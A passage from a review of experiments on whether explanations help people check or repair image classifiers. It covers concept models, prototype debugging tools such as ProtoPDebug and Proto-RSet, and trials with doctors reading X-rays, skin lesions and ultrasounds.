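The gain over working alone came entirely from birds the model had classified correctly. On the two birds it got wrong, people seem to have done best without help, although none of the differences on those birds was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People accepted about 45% of the wrong labels when they saw only labels, about 50% when they could also see concepts, and about 40% when they could change the concepts. By the formula from the last section, 88% of the labels that people accepted were right in the first two groups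 and 90% in the third.

People used the controls sensibly, changing 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly. When they changed at least one concept for a bird, they classified it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none. But people chose when to make changes, so the birds they did this for may have been the ones whose features they could see most clearly.

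People also learn less from correcting a box than it seems. Bogani and colleagues warned participants that the same combination of blue and grey boxes could produce different labels, because the model also uses how strongly it detects each concept. Clicking a box replaces that graded score with a full yes or no. A person can check whether the box's colour matches the bird, but can't check the score, which may also carry leaked information.

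The concept groups had another advantage. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups read a list of which features indicate which sparrow, with pictures showing where to look. This list could have helped people classify the birds even if the model's boxes had been useless. A group given the list and the label, but not the boxes, would have separated the effect of the list from that of the boxes.

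The three supported groups did not differ significantly in their overall trust in the model, but people who could change concepts were more confident in their own answers than people without support. In an exploratory analysis of birds the model had identified correctly, people who could only look at the boxes tended to reject the label more often when more of the boxes were wrong, while people who could change them did not. The difference between these two groups was barely significant, and neither group's trend was significant by itself. Still, the pattern fits Fok and Weld's warning that people may reject a right answer because the reason given for it is bad.

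Bogani and colleagues' other study, in which 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, gave a different result for wrong predictions. On these, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label (55%). People who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

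### Participants who never used the controls

Bogani and colleagues report that people who interacted with the bird model outperformed people who saw only its label. Of the 86 people who had the controls, 30 never changed a concept, and the finding depends on excluding them. With everyone included, people with the controls scored 83% and people who saw only the label scored 79%, a difference far from significant (*p* = 0.64). Without those 30, the scores were 86% and 79%, and the difference was just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.049).

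Random assignment makes groups comparable because careful and careless people are equally likely to end up in each. Excluding people because of what they did after being assigned undoes this. Some of the 30 may have been in a hurry or uninterested in birds. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, but it had no controls to ignore, so nobody could identify and exclude them.

The possible effect of this can be estimated from the published figures. For the average to rise from 83% to 86% when the 30 are left out, they must have scored about 77%, roughly nine points less than the others. If the same proportion of the label-only group also scored nine points less than the rest, leaving them out would raise that group's score from 79% to about 82%. The gap would then be four points, the same as with everyone included.

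Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. In the bird study, the odds of a right answer were 1.98 times as high for people with the controls as for people without support, and 2.69 times as high after the exclusion. In the email study, the ratio rose from 1.65 to 2.04, a smaller increase but not a negligible one. Changing a concept for an email did not make people more accurate on that email, so the rise in that study looks like the effect of selecting more attentive people.

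The results after the exclusion also don't show that controls help people catch errors. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on wrong predictions and from 89% to 91% on right ones. Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the wrong predictions, but there were four times as many right ones, which contributed about 1.6 points to the overall rise, compared with about 1.0 from the wrong ones. Even after the exclusion, the group with controls did significantly better than the label-only group only when the model was right.

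Another set of exclusions affected the groups unevenly. The researchers recruited 551 people for the bird study and removed 209, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 had no support and nine had the controls. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. Analyzing only those 400 did not change the results, but that analysis also excluded the people who had failed the checks. If the checks removed careless people, the remaining participants without support were unusually careful, and the study may understate how much the model helped. Bogani and colleagues suggest instead that people without support overlooked the instructions in the checks because they were not used to reading text on the screen.

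A future experiment could give the label-only group its own optional tool, such as a button that enlarges the photograph. Researchers could then compare the people who used the tools in both groups, although the two tools might still attract different people. Comparing everyone as originally assigned remains the safest approach, and in the bird study it shows no reliable benefit from the controls.

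### Guiding where a classifier looks

In the bird study, participants could change what the model had detected. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) instead let people change which parts of a photograph a classifier used. They added controls to CHM-Corr, the classifier from the last section that compares patches of a bird with patches of training photographs. In the new version, CHM-Corr++, the user selects which squares to compare from a seven-by-seven grid over the photograph, and the classifier gives a new label with new matching photographs. In one example, the classifier labelled a cardinal a summer tanager when it compared only squares on the body, but labelled it correctly when the user added the beak.

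The 18 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the classifier's original label was right. Half of the labels in the pool were wrong. Participants saw a fixed explanation in 560 decisions and could use the grid in the other 840, which they did about twice per photograph.

The grid made almost no difference. Accuracy was 72.7% with fixed explanations and 73.6% with the grid. On wrong labels, it was 60.1% with fixed explanations and 59.4% with the grid. The study was small, and no group worked without an explanation, so it shows only that the grid added little to the matched patches.

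The reactions to each outcome suggest why.

| Original label | What happened when the user changed the squares | Correct decisions about the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The label stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | The label changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | The label stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | The label changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | The label changed to the right one | 65.4% |

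People seem to have treated a stable label as a sign that it was right. Stability is some evidence of that, but a classifier can give the same wrong label whichever part of the image it uses, and in those cases people accepted nearly half of the wrong labels. Even when the classifier switched to the right species, people accepted the original wrong label about a third of the time. They then had two candidate labels and often no way to tell which was right.

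The verification hypothesis predicts this, because choosing different squares reveals more about the classifier than about the bird. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) offer two other explanations. Most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the photograph, so the classifier usually focused on a sensible area already. The classifier also often could not identify the right species, whichever part of the photograph it used. The controls might therefore help more with crowded scenes and a better classifier.

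### Answers that point to a place on the page

Vision-language models take a picture together with a question and answer in words. If the picture is a scanned document, an explanation can point to the words that contain the answer, and anyone who can read can check them. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a model called CoExVQA around this idea. It works in three steps:

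1. It makes a heatmap of the parts of the page that are relevant to the question.
2. It uses the heatmap to draw a rectangle around the place where it expects the answer.
3. It cuts out the rectangle, enlarges it and reads the answer from that piece alone.

The last step prevents the model from reading the answer from elsewhere on the page. If a user asks for the name of a university and the rectangle contains no name, nothing visible there supports the answer.

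In the user study, 17 unpaid volunteers, most of them students, first judged six answers, four right and two wrong. They accepted 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. People did not come close to separating right answers from wrong ones this well in any of the bird or ImageNet experiments.

If people maintained these rates on DocVQA, a standard collection of document questions, 83% of the answers they accepted would be right. This estimate uses the same formula as for the sparrows and assumes CoExVQA's accuracy on DocVQA, where it gives exactly the right answer 34% of the time.

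The study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to this success, because no group judged the answers without them. Participants could also see the page, so they could check a university's name, for example, by reading the letterhead. Only two answers were wrong, so one obvious mistake could account for much of the result.

In the next part of the study, participants saw six new examples without the model's answer and had to work it out from the explanations. They found the right answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% when it had been wrong. Their confidence was also lower when the model had been wrong, at 3.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.4, so the misplaced rectangles did not generally convince them.

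Participants found the rectangle more useful than the heatmap. On a 7-point scale, their average agreement was 6 that the rectangle helped them verify the answer, but only 3.7 that the heatmap matched where they would look. They also tended to agree that some heatmaps looked plausible but marked irrelevant regions. These ratings measure opinions rather than decisions, but they fit the hypothesis, since people can read what is in the rectangle but can only use the heatmap to decide where to search.

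The design lowers accuracy. On a larger collection of documents, CoExVQA was right 61% of the time, compared with 80% for Pix2Struct, a related model that reads the whole page and gives no explanation. A user who has time to check each answer might still prefer CoExVQA, but someone who cannot check would do better with Pix2Struct.

### Written reasons for a picture the reader cannot see

Blind people who use a vision-language model to describe their surroundings cannot check its explanations against the picture. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Believing without Seeing*. In one of their examples, a model cites a clock on a building and the shadows as evidence that a photograph shows noon, but the right answer is afternoon. The explanation sounds reasonable but doesn't give the time on the clock.

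He and colleagues calculate two scores that a user can see beside such an explanation. For *visual fidelity*, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether there is a clock on the building. A model with access to the picture answers them, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

*Contrastiveness* measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. The method hides the answer wherever it appears in the explanation, then uses another model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

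contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the options

In the clock example, the text supports "noon" at 0.98, "afternoon" at 0.72 and "morning" at 0.01. The score is 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57, so the user can see that the reasons fit another answer almost as well. Visual fidelity is 0.50 because some of the details are wrong.

To test the scores, He and colleagues showed people a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. Participants said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. Thirty people gave 300 judgements for each type of score on each of two collections of questions. One comparison group saw only the explanation, and another saw the explanation with a random number presented as a score.

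The product of the two scores worked best. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, it raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, and people accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often. They also rejected right answers 5.3 points less often, so the score did not just make them more suspicious. The results were in the same direction on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs.

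These percentages leave out "unsure" answers. If low scores led people to answer "unsure" on the hardest questions, accuracy would rise among the remaining answers even if nobody had judged any question better. The experiment also had no group that saw the answer without an explanation, so it measures the value of the scores, not of the written reasons.

People did about equally well whether the researchers presented the same score as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or general "AI confidence". The score helped to the extent that it tracked whether the answer was right. In effect, other models did the checking and people saw the result. Experts who reviewed 210 of the automatic questions found that the checking model had answered 95% of them correctly, but a user who cannot see the picture cannot notice the errors in the other 5%. He and colleagues leave tests with blind and low-vision people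 to future work.

A score is less obviously helpful when people can inspect the evidence themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this with text instead of pictures. Paid raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. When the assistant showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence, the raters relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better if the assistant was right and no worse if it was wrong.

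Jain and colleagues then let the assistant decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people. The combination was right 91.3% of the time when those people saw the evidence and 89.3% when they had no help, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. This supports Fok and Weld's hypothesis, since people can check a claim using a quotation but not using a verdict. But the benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, and the forms of help that showed more of the assistant's opinion became harmful. None of the image studies above measured whether practice changed their results.

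## Experiments on repairing a model through its explanations

Correcting the striped-chest score for one sparrow photograph changes only that prediction. If the model misses striped chests in deep shade, it will keep missing them. An engineer usually wants a lasting change, such as a different weight or a new round of training, which affects every future image, including those the model already gets right.

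### Correcting one prediction

The early evidence for correcting concepts came from simulations. Koh and colleagues (2020) had a program replace the model's concept scores with the true values and recalculate the prediction. On knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after it corrected several groups.

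These results assume an expert who never misjudges a concept. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist and a model might do better together than either would alone, but said that proving this would take careful studies with people. They also found that correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of one knee model, which had learned to prioritise the grade over the concepts.

Later simulations showed that it matters which concepts someone corrects. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that correcting well-chosen single concepts generally worked better than correcting whole groups. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ordinary concept models can become less accurate as someone corrects more concepts. The paper attributes this to leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information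 beyond the concept itself.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing concept scores to match the bird labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 61% of the errors but made 10% of the previously right predictions wrong. Out of 1,000 photographs, that is about 143 errors corrected and 76 introduced, or roughly one new error for every two corrected.

Some simulations also give the model more help than a user could. The classifier in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reads a caption of the image. Adding the top concept of the true class to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the classifier most often got wrong. But choosing that concept requires knowing the true class.

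Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people use sliders to correct a model's concept scores. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs with help from the model, which diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Seven of the twelve used the sliders. On photographs where they changed any scores, they changed 2.5 on average, and only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

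The changes mostly improved the accuracy of the concept scores or left it the same, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not weigh the concepts as people do. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and those who made none were right 78.0% of the time. A study of twelve people could miss a useful effect, however. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. Players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often but did not play significantly better.

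*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a memory that stores each correction and reapplies it to similar images. People don't have to repeat the correction, but the concept detector still makes the original mistake.

### Changing the model for every image

The quickest lasting edit is to delete a concept from the final layer. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) asked 30 people to do this for models that had learned shortcuts. The participants deleted an average of 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds, which improved the models about half as much as further training did. The deletions required no new images or retraining.

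Prototypes have no names, so people have to judge them by eye. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, present a tool called ProtoPDebug, which works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the tool shows the training images that match it most strongly and highlights the matching regions.
2. A person marks regions that show a shortcut as forbidden, either for one class or for all classes. They can also mark good regions to keep.
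3. The tool cuts out the marked regions and translates them into the network's internal numbers.
4. The network trains again with two extra penalties, and a new round begins. The process ends when the person finds no more shortcuts.

The retraining minimises

ordinary training loss + *λ*f × forgetting loss + *λ*r × remembering loss

where *λ*f and *λ*r set the strength of the penalties. The forgetting loss takes, for each class, the highest similarity between any of its prototypes and any forbidden region, and averages these values over the classes. If a species has two prototypes with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to a forbidden branch, the loss uses the 0.9, and training pushes that prototype away from the branch. The remembering loss takes the lowest similarity to any region marked as good and has a minus sign, so training pushes that similarity up.

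Bontempelli and colleagues first added coloured squares to the training pictures of three bird species. After they had marked one example of each square, the retrained network did as well on clean test pictures as one trained without the squares. An older method, which needs a person to outline the relevant pixels, did not do as well even with outlines for every training picture.

Bontempelli and colleagues then recruited lay people to find natural shortcuts in five species for which the background mattered most. In each round, ten new participants judged whether highlighted patches showed part of the bird or only background. They took 6 seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After two rounds of corrections, no background prototypes remained. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. One species' score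 rose from 0.67 to 0.93, but another's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

This is one of the few experiments in which lay people's judgements of an explanation led to a measurably better classifier. Their task was easy because anyone can tell a bird from a branch. They did not have to work out why the network had made a mistake or decide whether a label was right.

In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers made the corrections themselves. The network had learned to recognise COVID-19 partly from marks on the images. After the corrections, its F1 score on X-rays from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still poor.

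### How Proto-RSet removes a prototype in seconds

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after every round. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this with Proto-RSet, which prepares a large family of models in advance and lets the user choose among them. The name refers to the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. Finding that set for a whole network is not feasible, so Proto-RSet freezes the network and its prototypes and varies only the final weights, one per prototype. It then takes five steps:

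1. Find the weights *w*\* that give the lowest training loss, *L*(*w*\*). Because everything else is frozen, this is a standard problem with a single lowest point.
2. Choose the highest acceptable loss, *θ*. Donnelly and colleagues usually set it 10% above the minimum.
3. Approximate the loss near the lowest point by a smooth bowl:

   *L*(*w*) ≈ *L*(*w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*\*)

   The matrix *H* records how steeply the loss rises as the weights change, singly and in pairs. The formula has no slope term because the slope is zero at the bottom of a bowl.
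4. Keep all weights whose approximate loss is at most *θ*, which means

   (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*\*) ≤ 2(*θ* − *L*(*w*\*))

The weights that give an acceptable model form an ellipse when there are two weights, and an ellipsoid, the same shape in more dimensions, when there are more. Removing prototype *j* means keeping only the slice of the ellipsoid where *w*ⱼ = 0. This slice is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove further prototypes in the same way. If no part of the ellipsoid has *w*ⱼ = 0, every acceptable model needs the prototype, and the user gets a warning.

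An invented example with two prototypes shows why this differs from setting a weight to zero. Suppose both best weights are 1, the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. If the weights change by *a* and *b*, let the loss be

0.50 + 0.1*a*² + 0.16*ab* + 0.1*b*²

Removing the first prototype means *a* = −1. If the second weight stays the same, the loss is 0.60, which is over the limit. If the second weight rises by 0.8, the loss is 0.50 + 0.1 − 0.128 + 0.064 = 0.536, which is within the limit. Similarly, removing a prototype from one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird models roughly doubled the weight of another.

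The second weight can make up for the first because the two prototypes tend to respond to the same pictures. This is useful if both show the bird's wing, but if both show the same planted patch, removing one makes the model rely more on the other until the user removes that too. The limit on the loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the training pictures, where the shortcut works.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on images of birds, cars and dogs with six types of network. Preparing the family of models always took less than 20 minutes. They could then remove up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes without lowering test accuracy, and each removal usually took a few seconds or less.

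### The Proto-RSet user study

For the user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training picture of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The trained network had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged that 27 of them clearly showed only a square.

Participants had to find and remove such prototypes as quickly as possible. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, either for finding two or fewer of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes from pictures without a square. The remaining 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each, so at least about two thirds of them were not among the 27, though some may have shown part of a square. Only four people earned the bonus for removing all the errors within 30 minutes.

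The researchers then used other methods to remove the same prototypes each participant had chosen. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for accuracy.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

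Proto-RSet needed about one forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time. The proportional saving in the user's total time is smaller, because participants spent an average of 33.6 minutes on the whole task, nearly all of it looking at prototypes. With the same amount of looking, the task would take about 125 minutes using ProtoPDebug, almost four times as long. Retraining only the final layer was also fairly quick and equally accurate, but in Donnelly and colleagues' other tests it left some weight on prototypes it was supposed to remove.

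The accuracy figures come from pictures without squares, so they show that the edits did little damage but not whether they fixed the fault. If the network had relied on squares instead of learning about birds, it should have had room to improve on these pictures, but it did not improve with Proto-RSet. ProtoPDebug retrains the whole network and can teach it new features, which may be why its results varied so much in both directions. A more direct test would be to paste one species' square onto pictures of another and count how often the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tags.

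The participants also knew what to look for, so the study shows that lay people can remove a fault that someone has described to them, though many remove too little or too much.

### Refining a skin-cancer classifier

Donnelly and colleagues also edited a classifier that sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven categories. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either showed something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%.

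Proto-RSet flagged the tenth prototype as one that could not be removed without hurting accuracy. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning was useful, but it doesn't show that the prototype was medically sound. The model needed it to classify the test images accurately, and those images may contain the same shortcut as the training images.

To replace the tenth prototype, the researchers drew 25 new candidates at random from the training pictures. Nine of these also showed mainly background. After the researchers removed all 19 unwanted prototypes, 27 remained and accuracy was the same as at the start. Machine learning researchers did the editing, so the experiment doesn't show whether dermatologists would have picked the same prototypes.

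### Shortcuts that survive the edit

Removing a prototype with Proto-RSet removes one way the features affect the answer, but leaves the features unchanged. If the features respond to coloured squares, any remaining prototype may still respond to them too. Donnelly and colleagues examined the models made from the choices of one participant, who had found all 27 clear cases. In the model edited with Proto-RSet, seven prototypes still focused on squares. The participant had not marked those seven and could have removed them as well.

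Retraining does not always remove shortcuts either. With the same participant's choices, ProtoPDebug produced a model in which 21 prototypes (6.3%) focused on squares. In the experiment with natural shortcuts, the network stopped using most of the branches and sky that people had forbidden, but it began to use the sea for one species. People caught this in the next round because the sea was visible, but they could not have caught a shortcut like the JPEG compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, which never appeared in the prototypes.

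Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that deleting a concept can fail on its own, because the remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one or the model may have relied on it too heavily to perform well without it. Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It scores every training picture for the unwanted concept, such as "beach", and gives more weight to pictures that break the link between concept and class, such as a waterbird on grass.

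To set the weights, CBDebug shuffles the class labels, which breaks their link to the concept scores, and trains a small model to tell shuffled pairs of scores and labels from the original pairs. If *η* is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the picture's weight is *η*/(1 − *η*). For example, a waterbird on grass with *η* = 0.8 would get a weight of 4, while one on a beach with *η* = 0.2 would get 0.25. CBDebug also alters some of the pictures that fit the shortcut, for example by mixing in an image of bamboo, and then retrains the model.

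Deleting concepts improved accuracy by up to 26% on the worst-performing group of pictures, such as waterbirds on land, but this result depends on someone choosing the right concepts. When Enouen and Galhotra asked real users which named concepts were shortcuts, the users often disagreed. Bontempelli and colleagues' participants had an easier task because they only had to say whether a patch showed a bird.

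### Repairs shown by example

Many papers support their claims about debugging with a few selected cases. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, show an image of a bell tower that their model labelled "church" because of the concept "a bell". Lowering that concept's weight for "church" and raising it for "bell tower" corrected the label. They write that researchers have mostly judged such debugging qualitatively, because the choice of concept is subjective and depends on the user's knowledge. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TraCE*, likewise correct individual samples to illustrate how someone could debug their video model.

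Researchers can measure the effect of the edit, though it may be hard to score how well a person chooses a concept. The new weights apply to every picture with a bell, so a researcher can run the edited model on the whole test set and count how many bell towers it now gets right and how many churches it now calls bell towers. As with zeroing a single feature in a sparse layer, a researcher can't tell from one corrected photograph how many churches the model now mislabels.

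## Trials with doctors reading medical images

Participants in the bird experiments often could not tell whether a label was right because they did not know the species. A doctor knows what a diseased lung or a suspicious mole looks like, so they might be able to check an explanation that lay people could not.

Trials can measure the effect of a model's advice by comparing doctors who work alone with doctors who see the model's diagnosis. They can measure the added effect of an explanation by comparing doctors who see only the diagnosis with doctors who also see an explanation. Some trials lack one of these comparisons.

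### Heatmaps from a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can catch a faulty model this way. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

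The participants read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed the first two patients without a model's help and then saw a model's predictions for six more. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports that the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of these six patients and from deliberately biased models for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

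A random 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. The heatmaps for the biased models marked irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, gives the changes from the unaided accuracy of 73%:

| Model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
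| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and this difference was not significant. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. Some clinicians may not have known how to read a heatmap. But even those who recognised that the model's reason was poor still had to make the diagnosis themselves, because an 85-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia.

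The participants' main job is to treat patients, and specialists in reading X-rays might have made more of the heatmaps.

### Boxes compared with typical X-rays

An online experiment in the United States in 2022 had 220 participants, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 were physicians in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each participant read eight chest X-rays. They looked at the image first, then saw a suggested diagnosis that they could accept, edit or reject. The suggestion was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

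The participants believed that the suggestions came from an AI tool about as good as an expert, but radiologists had prepared both the suggestions and the explanations. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own. The second format resembles a prototype explanation, except that participants compare whole images.

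| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the suggestion was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on a right suggestion | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on a wrong suggestion | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to better diagnoses when the suggestion was right. The difference for wrong suggestions was not significant, but each physician saw only two of these, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Physicians also accepted the suggestion faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as "reliance without verification". The type of explanation did not significantly affect how confident physicians were in their diagnoses or how useful they found the advice, so they were probably unaware that it influenced them. Lay people in HIVE also accepted more wrong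 predictions with heatmaps than with ProtoPNet's prototypes.

Across all cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with typical X-rays. Accepting every suggestion would have made them right 75% of the time. No group worked unaided or saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

Judging by their ratings, radiologists recognised bad advice better than the other physicians did. On a nine-point scale, they rated right suggestions 1.2 points more useful than wrong ones, compared with a difference of 0.4 points for the other physicians. When the suggestion was right, boxes helped more than typical X-rays only when the tool expressed low confidence for radiologists, and only when it expressed high confidence for the other physicians.

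### Named features in melanoma diagnosis

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) gave doctors explanations in their own vocabulary. Their model looks for features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles), such as grey patterns or white lines. If it detects at least two melanoma features, it classifies the lesion as melanoma. The doctor sees the name of each feature and an outline of where the model found it. The diagnosis is therefore based on named concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, although the outlines come from Grad-CAM.

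The 116 clinicians who completed the study, all but one of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same 15 images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a person diagnoses correctly.

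Doctors' balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 66.2% to 72.3%, when they saw the model's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further change. The model alone reached 81% on the test set from which the researchers drew the study's images, so the average doctor would have done better by accepting every diagnosis.

The explanations had a clearer effect on doctors' confidence and trust. Compared with the second round, doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model's rose by 18%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often, 79.5% of the time, up from 77.1%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant. Doctors' trust did not depend on how certain the model was, even when the explanation showed its certainty. Their average trust rating was 6.95 out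 of 10 when the model was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

Everyone saw the explanations last, so some of the added confidence may have come from judging the same lesions a third time. When doctor and model both diagnosed melanoma, the doctor trusted the model somewhat more if it named the features the doctor had chosen in the first round. This is consistent with plausible explanations increasing trust, but the correlation was weak (0.23).

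A second experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images after seeing an improved model's diagnosis, then again after seeing its explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant difference. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

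Chanda and colleagues (2025) suggest several reasons for the different result. The new model was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence after every image. Practice could also have contributed, because the explanations again came last and no group repeated the images without them. The researchers doubt that practice mattered much, because radiology studies have found that doctors remember few of the images they have read.

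This experiment also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Without explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points per case when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Difficult lesions may cause both disagreement and longer inspection. Still, the pattern suggests that doctors inspect a case less closely when the model makes the same mistake they do, which weakens this kind of oversight.

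### Models that are interpretable by design

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of ProtoPNet that estimates a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. The model gives a range of about two weeks. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, judged 65 images in each of three rounds.

The participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw the prototypes. Only the first improvement was significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days.

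Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the prototypes, six clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. One of the four said the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm and stop looking at its estimates. Another clinician complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would. Some of this variation could be chance, since nobody repeated the second round to show how much a person's error changes under the same conditions.

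Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether clinicians relied on the model at the right times. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a clinician working alone estimates 180. If the model estimates 190, the clinician should move towards its estimate, but if it estimates 230, the clinician should not. Clinicians acted appropriately in this sense for 65.8% of images when they saw no explanations and 69.2% when they did. The difference was not significant.

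The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, while their stated trust in the model did not change significantly. Their willingness to use such algorithms at work fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 afterwards. None had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and the task was unusual because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

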